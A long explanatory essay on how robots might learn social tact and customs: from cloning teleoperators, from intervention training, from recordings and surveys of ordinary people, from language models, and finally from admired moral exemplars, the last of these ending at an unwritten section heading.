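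Ten times a second, the software computed 122 numbers describing the situation, including the colour of the bath and the time since the child last did anything. The researchers trained a model on 29 children's sessions to estimate how likely the operator was to have chosen each action at that moment. (The project's page, MIT Media Lab's *Learning from the Wizard*, lists 37 participants in this phase.) When the robot ran by itself, it chose each action at random, weighted by those probabilities. It therefore copied how often the operator did things as well as when, and didn't always choose the most likely action.

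In a randomised experiment, a further 85 children played with the tablet alone, the teleoperated robot or the autonomous one. The researchers found no significant difference between the two robots on 11 measures of the children's behaviour, but both differed from the tablet alone on many of them. Children with a robot chose to play for longer, made more of the complex colours, smiled more and looked down at the screen less.

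Another experimenter, who did not know which robot a child had played with, asked whether a person had been controlling it. Of the children who had played with the autonomous robot, 52.8% thought so, compared with 47.2% of those whose robot really did have an operator. (An answer of "undecided" or "both" counted as half a vote each way.)

This is good evidence that a clone can keep most of what an operator adds to a simple game, but weaker evidence that the two robots were equally good. If the researchers divided the 85 children about evenly, each group had about 28, and comparing two groups of that size would probably detect only fairly large differences, of around three-quarters of a standard deviation. We can also learn little about the operator's social skill from the children's guesses, because she could use only the same 30 actions.

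The result does show how conservative the T² bound is. Ten minutes of play at ten steps a second is 6,000 steps, so the bound is informative only if the model errs less than once in 6,000 predictions. Predictions of a person's exact timing are surely worse than that. The robot did well anyway, presumably because a badly timed "Red?!" does no lasting harm. The child carries on mixing colours, and the next moment looks much like the ones in the records.

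### Copying an operator's joystick

Disney Research has applied the same idea to movement. In *Autonomous Human-Robot Interaction via Operator Imitation*, Christen, Müller and colleagues (2025) worked with a two-legged robot character 66 centimetres tall, with antennas and light-up eyes. An expert operator steered it with a handheld controller while two people took turns walking around with it in a motion-capture studio.

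The operator acted out a default manner and four moods. By default, the robot followed the person and retreated if they walked towards it. When shy, it approached carefully and looked at the ground. When angry, it shook its head and walked off; when sad, it turned away with its head down; and when happy, it ran after the person and sometimes danced. The recordings totalled 37 minutes.

So little data was enough because the model only had to imitate the operator's joystick and button commands. Software from an earlier project already controlled the motors, turning commands such as "walk forwards, look left" into steps that kept the robot upright.

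It predicts joystick commands and button presses separately. For the joysticks, it uses diffusion, a technique also used in image generators. During training, the researchers add random noise to recorded commands, and the model learns to restore the originals. When the robot runs, the model starts from pure noise and refines it in eight passes, guided by the person's recent position relative to the robot and the immediately preceding commands. This produces half a second of plausible joystick movement. A classifier then determines whether to press a button, for example to start a dance or switch from walking to standing.

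One reason to use diffusion is that people don't respond to the same situation the same way each time. If an operator sometimes passes a person on the left and sometimes on the right, a model that gives a single best guess may steer between the two, straight at the person. In simulation, when the robot should have been facing the person, Christen and colleagues' diffusion model was off by 44 degrees on average, compared with 58 for a similar model without diffusion. Its commands were also less jerky.

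Twenty people from the same organisation, none of them involved in the project, then tried the real robot. Each had four half-minute trials in which to guess whether the operator or the model was in control, while the operator pretended to steer throughout. Participants recognised the operator 55% of the time and the model 54% of the time, which is little better than chance. With only 80 guesses, though, their true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 65%. Three participants with more experience of robots found ways to tell the difference. Some noticed, for example, that the autonomous robot stopped following anyone who stepped outside the motion-capture area.

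The participants also spent a minute with each mood and chose its name from the list of four. They identified the happy, sad and angry robots 74% of the time and the shy one 68%, compared with 25% for guessing. They mistook the angry robot for a happy one in 26% of cases, because its shaking looked like excitement. Some thought the happy robot was angry because it had charged at them.

Christen and colleagues also ran the model on a humanoid robot without retraining it, which worked because the same joystick controlled both robots. The humanoid followed a person, turned and walked backwards in the default manner. They showed this on video but did not measure how well people received it.

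The ability to copy an operator's manner from 37 minutes of recordings and move it to a new body would be attractive for the tea robot. But the model copies only the manner. The researchers chose each mood by hand, and the model receives only the person's position and orientation over about the last third of a second, not their face or voice. If someone left the robot in its happy mood, it would dance for the weeping resident. Tact is needed to recognise when to be subdued, and a person still made that judgement here.

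Other work has taught robots specific courtesies in this way. For *XBG* (2024), researchers recorded 100 minutes of a teleoperated humanoid waving back at someone, shaking hands, taking an object that someone held out, and following a person who beckoned. In all four cases the person's gesture makes it fairly clear what the robot should do, but the difficult moments in the care home often come without such a signal.

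### Actions without reasons

Demonstrations also leave out why the operator acted, which a teacher might explain. Tyshka and Louie's *Interactive Task Learning for Social Robots* compared teaching by demonstration with teaching by explanation in a pilot study. Fourteen people with no special training taught a talking robot a hotel concierge's tasks, such as greeting guests, checking them in and recommending restaurants.

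In one version, the participant played the concierge in a mock conversation, and the robot later copied the reply from the recorded moment most similar to the current one. In the other, the robot asked questions about the job, such as what to do next, and the participant explained it, including what to do if a guest said a particular thing. The software turned the answers into a branching plan.

Spoken teaching helped participants see what the robot had learned and let them correct its mishearings, but most preferred demonstrating and found it easier. This seems natural, since people who are good with guests often can't say what they do. The teachers most likely to have tact may therefore be the least willing to explain it, and a robot that learns from their demonstrations will have to infer their reasons from what they did.

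A care home could still ask operators for their reasons where those matter most. After withdrawing the robot from the weeping resident, for example, the operator could add a note that the woman's sister had died. Engineers could then keep the robot from learning to withdraw whenever someone cries.

### Corrections before the robot acts

The robots that learned from recordings got no help once they were working alone. DAgger would provide it, but the learner has to make mistakes for the expert to comment on. That is harmless in a video game, but in a care home it would mean letting the robot barge in on residents so that an operator could mark each intrusion as wrong.

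In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem with a method that lets the teacher stop a mistake before anyone sees it. They call it SPARC, for Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies.

The robot starts with no policy, and a teacher chooses its actions on a tablet. Once she has made some choices, the robot begins to propose actions, which appear on the tablet first. The teacher can confirm a proposal, cancel it or choose something else. If she does nothing, the robot carries out the proposal after a short delay. Each of her decisions becomes training data, which the robot uses immediately in its next proposals.

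Senft and colleagues tested this with 75 children aged eight to ten in two schools in Plymouth. Each child played a game about food chains on a large touchscreen, with a small humanoid robot as tutor. The child had to keep ten animals alive by moving them to things they could eat. The robot could congratulate or encourage the child, repeat the rules, point something out, or drag an animal closer to its food. It had 655 possible actions, counting every combination of animals and objects. It chose among them using 210 numbers that described the state of the game and what had just happened.

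A learner with that many inputs would normally need a great deal of data. SPARC reduced this need by having the teacher indicate which features of the game had mattered to her choice. The software stored the action with only those features, and later looked for stored examples whose features matched the current situation. The teacher's selections also capture a little of the reasoning that an ordinary demonstration leaves out.

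In one logged session, the robot proposed encouraging the child about 15 seconds into the game, and the teacher confirmed it two seconds later. Soon afterwards the robot proposed congratulations, but a bird in the game then died, and the teacher had the robot move a dragonfly towards a fly instead. Later she ignored another proposal to congratulate and moved a mouse nearer to some wheat. The child tried a few other animals and then fed the mouse.

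Twenty-five children had this supervised robot, all with the same teacher. Training took a little over three hours of interaction in total. The next 25 children had an autonomous robot, which ran the finished policy and carried out every action it proposed. The remaining 25 had a passive robot, which explained the game and then offered no help.

The autonomous robot reproduced the teacher's timing well. She tended to congratulate, encourage or give a hint at characteristic intervals after the child had fed an animal, and the researchers found evidence that the robot's intervals were the same. The robot was less accurate in how often it took each kind of action, and its frequencies clearly differed from hers for four of the five kinds they could compare. Senft and colleagues suspect that their matching method caused this, because it can use some stored examples far more than others. A tutor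 that encourages children at the right moments but too often could still be tiresome.

Children with either active robot found more of the correct feeding moves than children with the passive one, and the supervised and autonomous groups did not differ. This is encouraging but not surprising, since the active robots could put an animal next to its food. However, the amount children learned did not differ meaningfully between the three groups. On tests before and after the game, children with the passive robot gained 12% of the knowledge they had been missing, compared with 11% for those with the supervised robot and 14% for those with the autonomous one.

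SPARC was also meant to reduce the teacher's workload, but by the researchers' measure it did not. They expected her to accept more of the robot's proposals and choose fewer actions herself as it improved. Instead, the numbers of proposals she accepted, proposals she rejected and actions she chose herself all stayed roughly flat over the 25 sessions.

Her diary is more favourable. In the early sessions she "found it difficult to know how best to respond" and cancelled everything to be safe. By the fourth she was accepting some suggestions but found the robot "a bit overwhelming". From about the twelfth she let it carry out many of its suggestions and had enough spare attention to type notes at the start of a session. Near the end she wrote that controlling it was really easy, though she still tended to block suggestions she knew were good.

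The diary and the counts are consistent if the teacher was getting better at her job while the robot was not reducing the number of decisions she had to make. Senft and colleagues attribute the problem to the robot proposing actions too often, which sometimes left her no time to judge them properly. This is a serious problem in a method that treats silence as consent, because a care-home operator who was busy with another robot would let through whatever this one proposed. It would be safer to require an explicit yes before the robot enters a bedroom, and to let silence count as consent only for minor actions like a greeting in the corridor.

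All of these results come from one teacher, a psychology PhD student who did not know the hypotheses at the time and later became a co-author of the paper. The researchers say that another teacher might have had different results. They compared the learned policy only with doing nothing, and they acknowledge that a hand-written or even random policy might have done as well. This seems to me the paper's most important caveat, because the case for learning from operators depends on their judgement adding something that a few simple rules would not.

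SPARC has another advantage, independent of these results. A teacher vets each action during training, so she is accountable for it. Once the policy runs alone, she can no longer stop its mistakes, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for them just because the policy was trained on her records.

### Training on interventions at scale

In the largest recent systems, the robot works by itself, and an expert takes over to correct it once it has made a mistake. At Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (*π*0.6*, 2026) trained robots this way to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

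The RECAP method begins with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task many times, and an expert operator watches some of the attempts and steps in when needed. As in DAgger, the model learns from these corrections how to recover from the kinds of mistakes it makes in practice.

RECAP also learns from the robot's unaided attempts, including the bad ones. A second model estimates how far the robot is from finishing, and the software uses these estimates to label each action as helpful or not. The robot's policy trains on all the actions and their labels, but when the robot is working, the software prompts it for only helpful actions. The software automatically labels everything an operator does during an intervention as helpful. Amin and colleagues admit that this is a simplification, because operators don't always act well and their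 interventions can be disruptive.

In each of two rounds, the researchers collected 600 unaided attempts at the box task and 360 with interventions. By the end, the robot succeeded about 90% of the time at both folding a box and labelling it within ten minutes. On the espresso and more varied laundry tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failures compared with a version trained only on demonstrations. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

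On a laundry task, a version trained with corrections but without the unaided attempts did worse than the full method. Physical Intelligence explains that a person can usually spot and fix an obvious mistake, but cannot show the robot how to be slightly faster or more reliable at every moment. The same probably applies to tact. An operator would step in if the robot moved between the resident and her visitor, but might repeatedly let a slightly brusque "good afternoon" pass.

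For the company's next model, *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) dealt with uneven demonstrations by labelling them. They trained the model on good and poor demonstrations, failures and videos of people, and labelled each robot recording with its speed, any mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. The researchers explain that without such labels, a model tends to average the good and bad ways of doing a task. With the labels, a user can ask for fast, top-quality work without mistakes. The model could fold a T-shirt with a robot that had never trained on laundry, about as well as expert operators on their first try with that robot.

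None of these researchers tested their models on a social task. The experiments measured outcomes such as whether a shirt was neatly folded or a sweet potato ended up in the air fryer. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to other firms. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes uses such as loading a dump truck, handling ingredients and smoothing the edges of machine parts. After each test on the robot, developers look at where it failed and choose the next demonstrations to record accordingly.

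A care home could try the same routine, but it would have to decide what counts as a failure. In RECAP, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and every step before a success carries a small penalty, so that the robot learns to finish quickly. If a home scored the tea round this way, with a delivered cup as success, the robot would learn to enter and leave the weeping woman's room as fast as it could. The home would do better to use quality scores like those of Ai and colleagues, and to have someone who is tactful and knows the resident well grade each visit for tact.

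### Likeness to one operator

The social experiments avoid this difficulty by using the operator as the standard. The researchers tested whether the robot behaved as she did, or whether people could tell the difference, rather than whether it behaved well. This is a sensible way to start when nobody can define good behaviour precisely, and the clones did well. But matching the operator doesn't show that she was worth copying. In Plymouth, the robot matched the effects of a tutor who had made no measurable difference to what children learned.

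The standard is also narrow. SPARC copied one teacher in one game, and Disney's model copied one operator in one studio, with one person at a time. MIT's robot had a birdbath and 30 actions. Someone who trained a tea robot on a single operator's records could reasonably hope that it would act much as that operator does on ordinary afternoons in that home. These experiments give little reason to expect it to do as well with another operator, or when a second person is in the room.

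A more demanding experiment would train the robot on several operators and then test it in a care home where none of them had worked. Residents and staff would rate each visit without knowing whether a person, the learned policy or a short list of hand-written rules was in control. If they rated the learned policy higher than the rules, that would be evidence that it had learned some of the operators' tact. If they rated the two equally, the home could use the rules and would not need to record operators.

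## The case for learning customs from ordinary people

A custom belongs to a community, so a single operator is a poor source for it. Whether a carer should wait for an answer after knocking depends on what carers in that place generally do and what residents and colleagues expect. Nobody can tell from one operator's records alone whether she was following the custom or only her own habit.

Suppose 70% of the carers in a town knock and wait for an answer, and the rest knock and walk straight in. A company that trains its tea robot on one carer, chosen at random, has a 30% chance of copying the minority habit. Recording her for another month won't help, because the extra data only show more precisely what she does. If the company records 25 carers and has the robot do what most of them do, the chance of copying the minority habit falls below 2%.

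Ordinary people are also plentiful. They greet each other, queue and make way all day without anyone paying them to demonstrate. However, their bodies differ from a robot's, and they seldom explain their behaviour.

### Watching people deal with each other

*Data-Driven HRI* (Liu, 2017) describes a robot shopkeeper that learned its job from recordings of people. Liu worked on the project with Dylan Glas, Takayuki Kanda and Hiroshi Ishiguro. Members of their laboratory acted out 178 visits to a small camera shop, four taking turns as the shopkeeper and ten as customers. Sixteen depth sensors on the ceiling tracked where everyone stood, and phones picked up what they said. Nobody labelled the recordings or wrote any dialogue for the robot.

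People rarely say or do exactly the same thing twice, so the software first grouped shopkeepers' sentences that had similar wording and stopping places that were close together. It also recognised a few standard arrangements of two people, such as talking face to face or standing together at a product. A classifier then learned which kind of shopkeeper action tended to follow each customer action. If a customer asked the price of a camera, the robot chose the most likely response, spoke a typical sentence from that group and moved to the matching position.

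Seventeen paid participants then played the customers. According to Robohub's *Robot's Delight* (2017), the robot behaved correctly 84.8% of the time, although the speech recogniser correctly recognised only 76.8% of what customers said. The robot could respond correctly to some misheard speech because the same recogniser had produced the training data. The recogniser often transcribed "this camera" as "scammer", so the robot had learned to respond to "scammer" as if it meant a camera. A version without the grouping, which copied the response from the most similar recorded moment, did much worse, and participants rated it as less socially appropriate.

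A coder judged 201 of the robot's 1,281 actions to be wrong. The most common cause was a question that had seldom come up in training, such as how two cameras compared. Another 23 mistakes happened because the robot did not take earlier parts of the conversation into account. Several times a customer asked to be left alone, the robot replied "no problem", and soon afterwards it offered to help again. This would be annoying from a human assistant, but Liu reports that the participants did not seem to mind. However, *Analysis of Robot Errors in Social Imitation Learning*, a later study of this kind of robot, found that its inappropriate or incomprehensible behaviour sometimes frustrated or confused people. Liu's next system used the history of the conversation and learned to take the initiative when a customer left an opening.

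It is less clear how much of the robot's courtesy came from watching people. The researchers had told the human shopkeepers to let customers browse and to introduce products gently, and had asked everyone to avoid haggling and keep to the cameras. The robot therefore learned a tidy version of shop manners that the researchers had partly specified. Liu suggests that sensors in a chain of real shops could record hundreds of thousands of examples within months. Those would be closer to actual custom but would include the shop assistants' bad habits.

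Liu also studied the etiquette of pointing out one person to another. After observing how people do this, Liu built a model that weighs being understood against being polite. People found the robot's pointing more polite and more natural when it used this model than when it used one designed only to be understood.

Gaze is another part of manners that people learn without instruction. *Learning Nonverbal Cues in Multiparty Social Interactions for Robotic Facilitators* (Martin-Ozimek, Jayarathne and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of a teacher, a music teacher and a musician leading small groups to compare two kinds of behavioural cloning. An ordinary clone outputs one predicted movement, while an implicit clone scores many candidate movements and chooses one that fits the situation well. The implicit clone brought its gaze to within about one degree of the target in 96% of short test episodes,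 compared with 93% for the ordinary clone. It also moved more smoothly, but followed the humans' path less closely.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because each episode lasted under two seconds and its target was wherever the human facilitator had ended up looking. The models had to move the gaze there convincingly, but they did not have to decide who in the group needed a glance of encouragement. When the researchers also tried to generate whole-body poses, the results did not look human. They did not ask people to judge the behaviour, and they plan to try it in live groups next.

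Valls Mascaro and Lee (2025) took a different approach to whole-body movement. They started with a large collection of motion recordings of two people greeting each other, dancing or handing things over. Software converted one person's movements into those of a two-armed robot. They then trained a model to predict both partners' next movements by repeatedly adjusting each prediction to fit the other.

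Directly translating a person's movements to a robot can fail at the most important moments, when the partners need to touch. If the robot is shorter than the person it imitates, its handshake may have the right shape but miss the other hand. Valls Mascaro and Lee therefore trained their model to put more weight on the distance between the partners as they came close. On a measure of whether the robot touched its partner when the original human had, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.55, compared with 0.21 for direct translation.

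On a real robot, the method worked for waving back at someone. For the handshake, the robot raised its hand to the right height, but the person had to stand at a distance because the robot's camera lost track of anyone who came too close. The robot also stayed in one spot, since moving its base and arms together made it unstable. Because movements are hard to translate from one body to another, Christen and colleagues used an operator's joystick commands instead of recordings of two people.

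The robot also needed a written prompt such as "handshake" or "wave". It had learned how people shake hands, but a person had to recognise when a handshake was appropriate.

### Inferring costs from the way people walk

A robot in a care home spends much of its day getting past people in corridors. Engineers could train it to copy the paths people take, but it would have little to guide it in a corridor that looked different. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goals or penalties that would explain people's behaviour, and the robot acts on those.

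Suppose engineers film 100 people as each passes someone coming the other way. Ten walk straight on, leaving a gap of 40 cm. Sixty step aside, which leaves 80 cm and adds 10 cm to their walk. Thirty keep close to the wall, which leaves 120 cm and adds 40 cm. The engineers guess that people dislike walking further and dislike gaps of less than 120 cm. They use *a* for how much people dislike each extra 10 cm of walking, and *b* for how much they dislike each 10 cm by which the gap falls short of 120 cm.

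| Path | Extra walking | Missing from the gap | Cost | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0 cm | 80 cm | 8b | 10 |
| Step aside | 10 cm | 40 cm | a + 4b | 60 |
| Keep to the wall | 40 cm | 0 cm | 4a | 30 |

People don't always take the cheapest path, so a common version of the method assumes that the probability of a path is proportional to e^(−cost). The difference between two costs is then the logarithm of how many times more often people chose the cheaper path:

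8b − (a + 4b) = ln(60/10) ≈ 1.79

4a − (a + 4b) = ln(60/30) ≈ 0.69

Adding the two equations gives 2a ≈ 2.48, so a is about 1.24 and b about 0.76. For these people, an extra 10 cm of walking is about as bad as losing 16 cm of space.

Suppose a linen trolley blocks part of the corridor. The robot can squeeze past the person with a 20 cm gap, for a penalty of 10b, or 7.6. It can also pull into a recess, which keeps the full gap but adds 40 cm to its route, for a penalty of 4a, or 5.0. The formula predicts that a person would choose the recess about 93% of the time, so the robot uses it, although nobody in the films did so.

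The method can handle a pure convention in the same way. If 90 of the 100 people passed on the right, passing on the left has an extra penalty of ln(90/10), or 2.2. That is equivalent to about 18 cm of walking, so the robot would keep right unless going left shortened its path by more than that.

The costs cover only what the engineers thought to measure. If people stay farther away from someone who is crying, but the software records only positions, it will average those larger distances with all the others. The robot will then pass too close to people who are crying and slightly too far from everyone else.

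### Recordings of robots in crowds

To learn such costs, or to clone the paths directly, researchers need many hours of data on polite movement among people. Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, note that Kretzschmar and colleagues had earlier applied inverse reinforcement learning to about an hour of data. For SCAND, four people used joysticks to steer a four-legged robot and a wheeled one around the University of Texas campus in Austin. They covered 25 miles in 8.7 hours, including trips through the crowds near the football stadium on two match days. Labels mark the social situations on each trip, such as walking past a group in conversation or crossing a queue.

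Karnan and colleagues cloned the drivers' behaviour and tested the result with 14 people indoors. In one test the person stood in the robot's way, and in another the person and the robot approached each other. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants gave the clone 4.39 for being considerate of their presence, compared with 2.86 for a standard route planner. The scores for how safe they felt were 4.71 and 2.89. These differences are large, but the standard planner had no social rules. Adding one rule, to leave a metre of space, might have closed much of the gap.

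The researchers also trained a classifier to identify which of two drivers had been steering from ten seconds of data. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They conclude that there is more than one acceptable way to move through a crowd. Some of the difference between the drivers may come from how they handled the joystick, since the classifier could use the joystick commands. Either way, a robot trained on one driver would pick up personal style along with local custom, which supports recording many people.

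Data from teleoperated robots is expensive to collect. *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (2023) therefore presents MuSoHu, a dataset recorded from the point of view of people walking. Such data is cheaper to collect and closer to ordinary custom, but it shows how bystanders react to a pedestrian. They may give a robot more room or stop to look at it.

The largest successor, *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026), combines 29 hours of data from teleoperated or hand-guided robots with about 72,000 pedestrian paths recorded by overhead cameras. Eight teams in five countries took part, choosing busy times and awkward places such as blind corners, narrow corridors and doorways. Nearly 2,000 of the robot trips went past people in conversation, and more than 300 crossed a queue.

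At four of the sites, the robots could also say phrases such as "Excuse me" and "Please give way", and the data record when the operator chose to use them. This is useful because people get through a crowded corridor partly by talking. These records could help a robot learn how long to wait behind someone before speaking.

Marpally and colleagues explain why fixed rules work badly here. A robot that always keeps the same minimum distance behaves well in an empty hall but may freeze in a crowd. A rule to keep to one side suits some countries but not others. In their tests, models trained on narrower data to predict pedestrians' movements did not work well in such varied places. But ACME's range is also limited, since seven of its eight sites are university campuses and the other is a science museum. Few of the people in it are likely to be frail, and none are in their own bedrooms.

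Privacy rules removed more of the information a robot would need to be tactful. Three teams blurred faces and three others masked whole bodies. The researchers supply the outlines and joint positions of the people they obscured, so a robot can still learn how much room to give somebody, but it would have trouble learning to give more room to somebody who looks upset.

### Asking people what one should do

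Watching people is also a poor way to learn what is forbidden. In a well-run home, nobody reads the letters on a resident's bedside table, so the recordings don't show anyone doing it or reacting to it. A robot can't tell from them whether reading the letters is wrong or just never came up.

One way round this is to ask people what the norms are. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, showed 80 people pictures of scenes such as a library, a restaurant and a beach. Some had a minute per scene to list what one is supposed to do there, and others listed what one is not allowed to do. The researchers then took the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight scenes. Most of the things one should do (70 of 80) were again specific to a single scene, but only 37 of the 80 prohibitions were.

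In a second study, 100 people only had to say whether a given norm applied to a scene. More than nine in ten recognised the prescriptions that belonged to the scene, including ones that few people had thought to list. About half accepted prescriptions taken from other scenes. They were slower to judge prohibitions, and accepted between 70% and 82% of them on average, whether or not they came from that scene. For a care home, this suggests showing staff and residents a list to judge as well as asking them to write one, and taking particular care over prohibitions, which people find harder to think of.

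The answers go into what Malle and colleagues call a starting norm base, along with material from training manuals and interviews. Each entry is a number D(A, C), as in Malle's earlier notation, but the scale now runs from −1 for forbidden to +1 for required. Efficiency also counts as a norm, with a mild force of perhaps 0.3. If waiting for an answer at the door has a force of 0.7, the tea robot should wait, because being slow breaks only the weaker norm.

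People then improve the list by playing a game with the robot, in text or virtual reality. A player might tell the robot to deliver Ms Jones's medication, and it would propose a series of steps. The player can say that it has misjudged the situation, left out a step such as announcing itself, or put two steps in the wrong order. Mistakes in the game harm nobody, so the robot can propose things that it should never try on a ward. The software can also point out where players contradict each other. As of 2020, the method had yet to be fully tested.

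The US military research agency DARPA helped fund this work. DSIAC's *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017) reports that an earlier DARPA-funded project had produced a formal model of human norms and an algorithm for learning them from human data. The project did not produce a robot that could follow those norms. The standard example was a phone that should silence itself in a library. In Live Science's *Please and Thank You*, the programme manager, Reza Ghanadan, says that the uncertainty in what people report makes norms extremely hard for machines to learn.

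People also volunteer judgments when a robot annoys them. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, consider a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told it that the mug is Casey's, that it must leave the mug alone, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. Their robot learns from all three kinds of information. It turns particular objections into general rules, accepts rules that people state outright, and estimates how likely each person is to own each object. If it knows that it must not throw away people's belongings, and someone stops it from throwing away a wallet, it infers from that one objection that the wallet probably belongs to somebody.

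### Customs that language models learned from text

All these projects began with a robot that had no information about manners. Language models have this information because they are trained on an enormous amount of writing in which people describe, recommend and complain about each other's behaviour. A designer can now describe the weeping resident and her visitor to a model and ask whether the robot should serve the tea. The model can give a sensible answer even if nobody has surveyed the care home. Its training text also covers many prohibitions that nobody is seen breaking.

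*GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely such answers match people's judgments. People rated how appropriate nine actions, from vacuuming to starting a conversation, would be for a robot in each of 3,000 virtual home scenes, and explained their ratings. Five language models then rated the same actions from written descriptions of the scenes. The best, GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.34 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

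This figure is low, but people also disagreed with each other, and a small neural network trained on the human ratings reached only 0.42. GPT-4o came fairly close to that without seeing any of the ratings, and the models available in late 2026 are much stronger.

GRACE improves the language model's guesses by adding people's explanations. The software reduces each explanation to a few categories, such as whether the person was busy, the room crowded or the action unsafe. A neural network then learns to predict the person's scores from these categories and the language model's scores. Correcting GPT-4o's scores without the explanations raised the correlation to 0.47, and including them raised it to 0.57. The same network can also infer a likely explanation from a person's scores. For a scene with someone lying on a sofa, it suggested that the person was not available.

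However, the explanations came from the same people whose ratings GRACE had to predict. A robot in a real home would have to ask somebody for an explanation, and that person could just as easily say whether to vacuum. The method would save effort only if one explanation helped with many later decisions. Doğan and colleagues have not tested this or tried GRACE on a physical robot.

The robot was meant to ask only when people were likely to disagree about a scene, but it was bad at recognising those scenes. On the larger set of scenes, the best classifier was right 56% of the time, after adjusting for the unequal numbers of scenes people agreed and disagreed about. Human judges were right 45% of the time, no better than guessing. So a robot that relies on a language model may fail to detect when local opinion is divided.

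Text also leaves out much of what people do with their bodies. An etiquette book may advise keeping a respectful distance, but it will not specify that people in a particular corridor leave about 80 cm, or how long after a knock a resident expects the door to open. Recordings capture these details directly, and the tutor robot in Plymouth learned its teacher's timing from them. Local habits, such as not entering the lounge during the afternoon quiz, may not be written down anywhere.

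This suggests using the language model to choose an action and demonstrations to learn how to perform it. Valls Mascaro and Lee similarly suggest that a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, could supply the prompt their robot needs, such as "wave". When a guest arrives, the model would output a prompt for a bow or a handshake, and the system trained on human pairs would produce the movement.

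In practice, social reasoning and movement are still hard to combine. *MUSON* (2025) pairs navigation decisions with five steps of reasoning, and describes an earlier dataset, SNEI, that adds explanations to scenes from SCAND. But *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), a survey, finds no single dataset that combines the robot's view, instructions or reasons in words, social reasoning and the actions that a robot can carry out. Engineers can train reasoning and movement separately, but they have little data for checking that a movement suits the reason for it. For example, a robot might correctly decide to apologise and withdraw, but reverse so fast that it doesn't seem apologetic.

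### Common behaviour and approved behaviour

One objection to learning from ordinary people is that the robot will also pick up their bad habits, such as talking over residents. In *Curiosity did not kill the robot*, the shopkeeper team of Doering, Liu and colleagues acknowledges a version of this problem when it writes that behaviour learned only from recorded data simply represents the most frequent patterns in it. Inverse reinforcement learning does not solve the problem, because it would treat talking over residents as evidence that the staff find it worthwhile. Malle and colleagues add that even sophisticated versions of the method fail to separate personal preferences from the norms of a community.

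The remedy is to measure separately the two parts of their definition of a norm, which are what people do and what they demand of each other. Suppose a care home films its staff and also asks staff and residents what one should do, using the scale from −1 to +1:

| Behaviour | How often staff do it when they could | What people say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Knocking before entering | 95% | +0.8 |
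| Talking over a resident | 60% | −0.6 |
| Offering a visitor tea | 15% | +0.4 |
| Reading a resident's letters | 0% | −0.9 |

A robot that copied the films would talk over residents more often than not and would rarely offer a visitor tea. If it also had the judgments, it could let residents finish speaking and regularly offer visitors tea, while still using the films to learn how the staff knock and hand over a cup. The last row matters too, because only the judgments distinguish a forbidden act from one nobody has thought of.

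Researchers already collect such judgments for robots. The SocNav2 dataset contains people's ratings of how socially acceptable a robot's behaviour is as it moves among people, and the earlier SocNav1 contains ratings of how much a robot's position would disturb people, according to *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025). GRACE uses similar ratings for household tasks. Someone has to ask for these ratings because people may not volunteer complaints. Few of the passengers whom Robovie misdirected complained, and a resident who depends on the staff has more reason than a passenger to keep quiet.

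The reply works where people do things they don't approve of, which probably covers most bad habits, but it doesn't help where a community approves of the wrong thing. If both staff and residents have come to think that talking over people is normal, the number in the table will be close to zero, and the robot will have no reason to behave better than they do.

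## The case for learning from moral exemplars

When most of a community has slipped into a bad habit, a few members may still behave well. In a care home where nearly everyone talks over the residents, one nurse may sit down by the bed, let the resident finish and answer what they said. In recordings of all the staff, her colleagues' behaviour would outweigh hers. A robot that learned from her alone could be more considerate than people in the home expect it to be.

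Suppose this nurse is called Ruth. Her colleagues can't say exactly what makes her so good with people, but when a new carer asks how to be tactful, they tell him to watch Ruth.

### Pointing at admired people

Linda Zagzebski's exemplarism starts from this kind of pointing, an idea she borrowed from a theory about words like "water" and "gold". On that theory, nobody needed a definition to use the word "water". People pointed at what was in the river and meant that stuff, whatever it was. They talked about it for thousands of years before chemists discovered it was H2O.

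Zagzebski thinks that moral terms work the same way. A good person is a person like Ruth, whatever that turns out to involve. We identify such people through admiration and then study them, as chemists studied water. The virtues are the traits that this study reveals.

Such a study can be surprising. Ruth's colleagues might put her tact down to her soft voice. Someone who followed her for a month might notice that she shouts at the deaf residents and they don't mind, and that she always gives people a chance to refuse her, asking "Shall I come back?" before she is through the door. Her colleagues would then learn something about tact itself as well as about Ruth.

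The theory also helps philosophers avoid a circular definition. Virtue ethicists generally hold that the best thing to do is what a virtuous person would do. But defining a virtuous person as someone with the virtues, and the virtues as the traits of virtuous people, doesn't help anyone who can't yet identify either. Under the theory, they can start by pointing to a particular person, such as Ruth.

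People can admire the wrong person. A carer whom everyone finds charming may be stealing from the residents. Exemplarism allows for this, because someone can stop counting as an exemplar after closer study. Mabaso (2020), in *Robots are not ethical like people*, quotes Zagzebski's view that people also learn whom to admire by seeing how others react. A new carer may at first admire the fastest worker, then change his mind after noticing whom the older nurses turn to when somebody dies.

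The comparison with water is weaker on what the samples have in common, because all water has the same chemical structure but admired people may be very different from one another. Ruth is gentle, while a colleague of hers earned everyone's respect by ordering a bullying son out of the building. Perhaps all they share is practical wisdom, in that each saw what the situation called for. Identifying that wisdom in both of them does not bring a robot any closer to having it.

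### Exemplarism in formal logic

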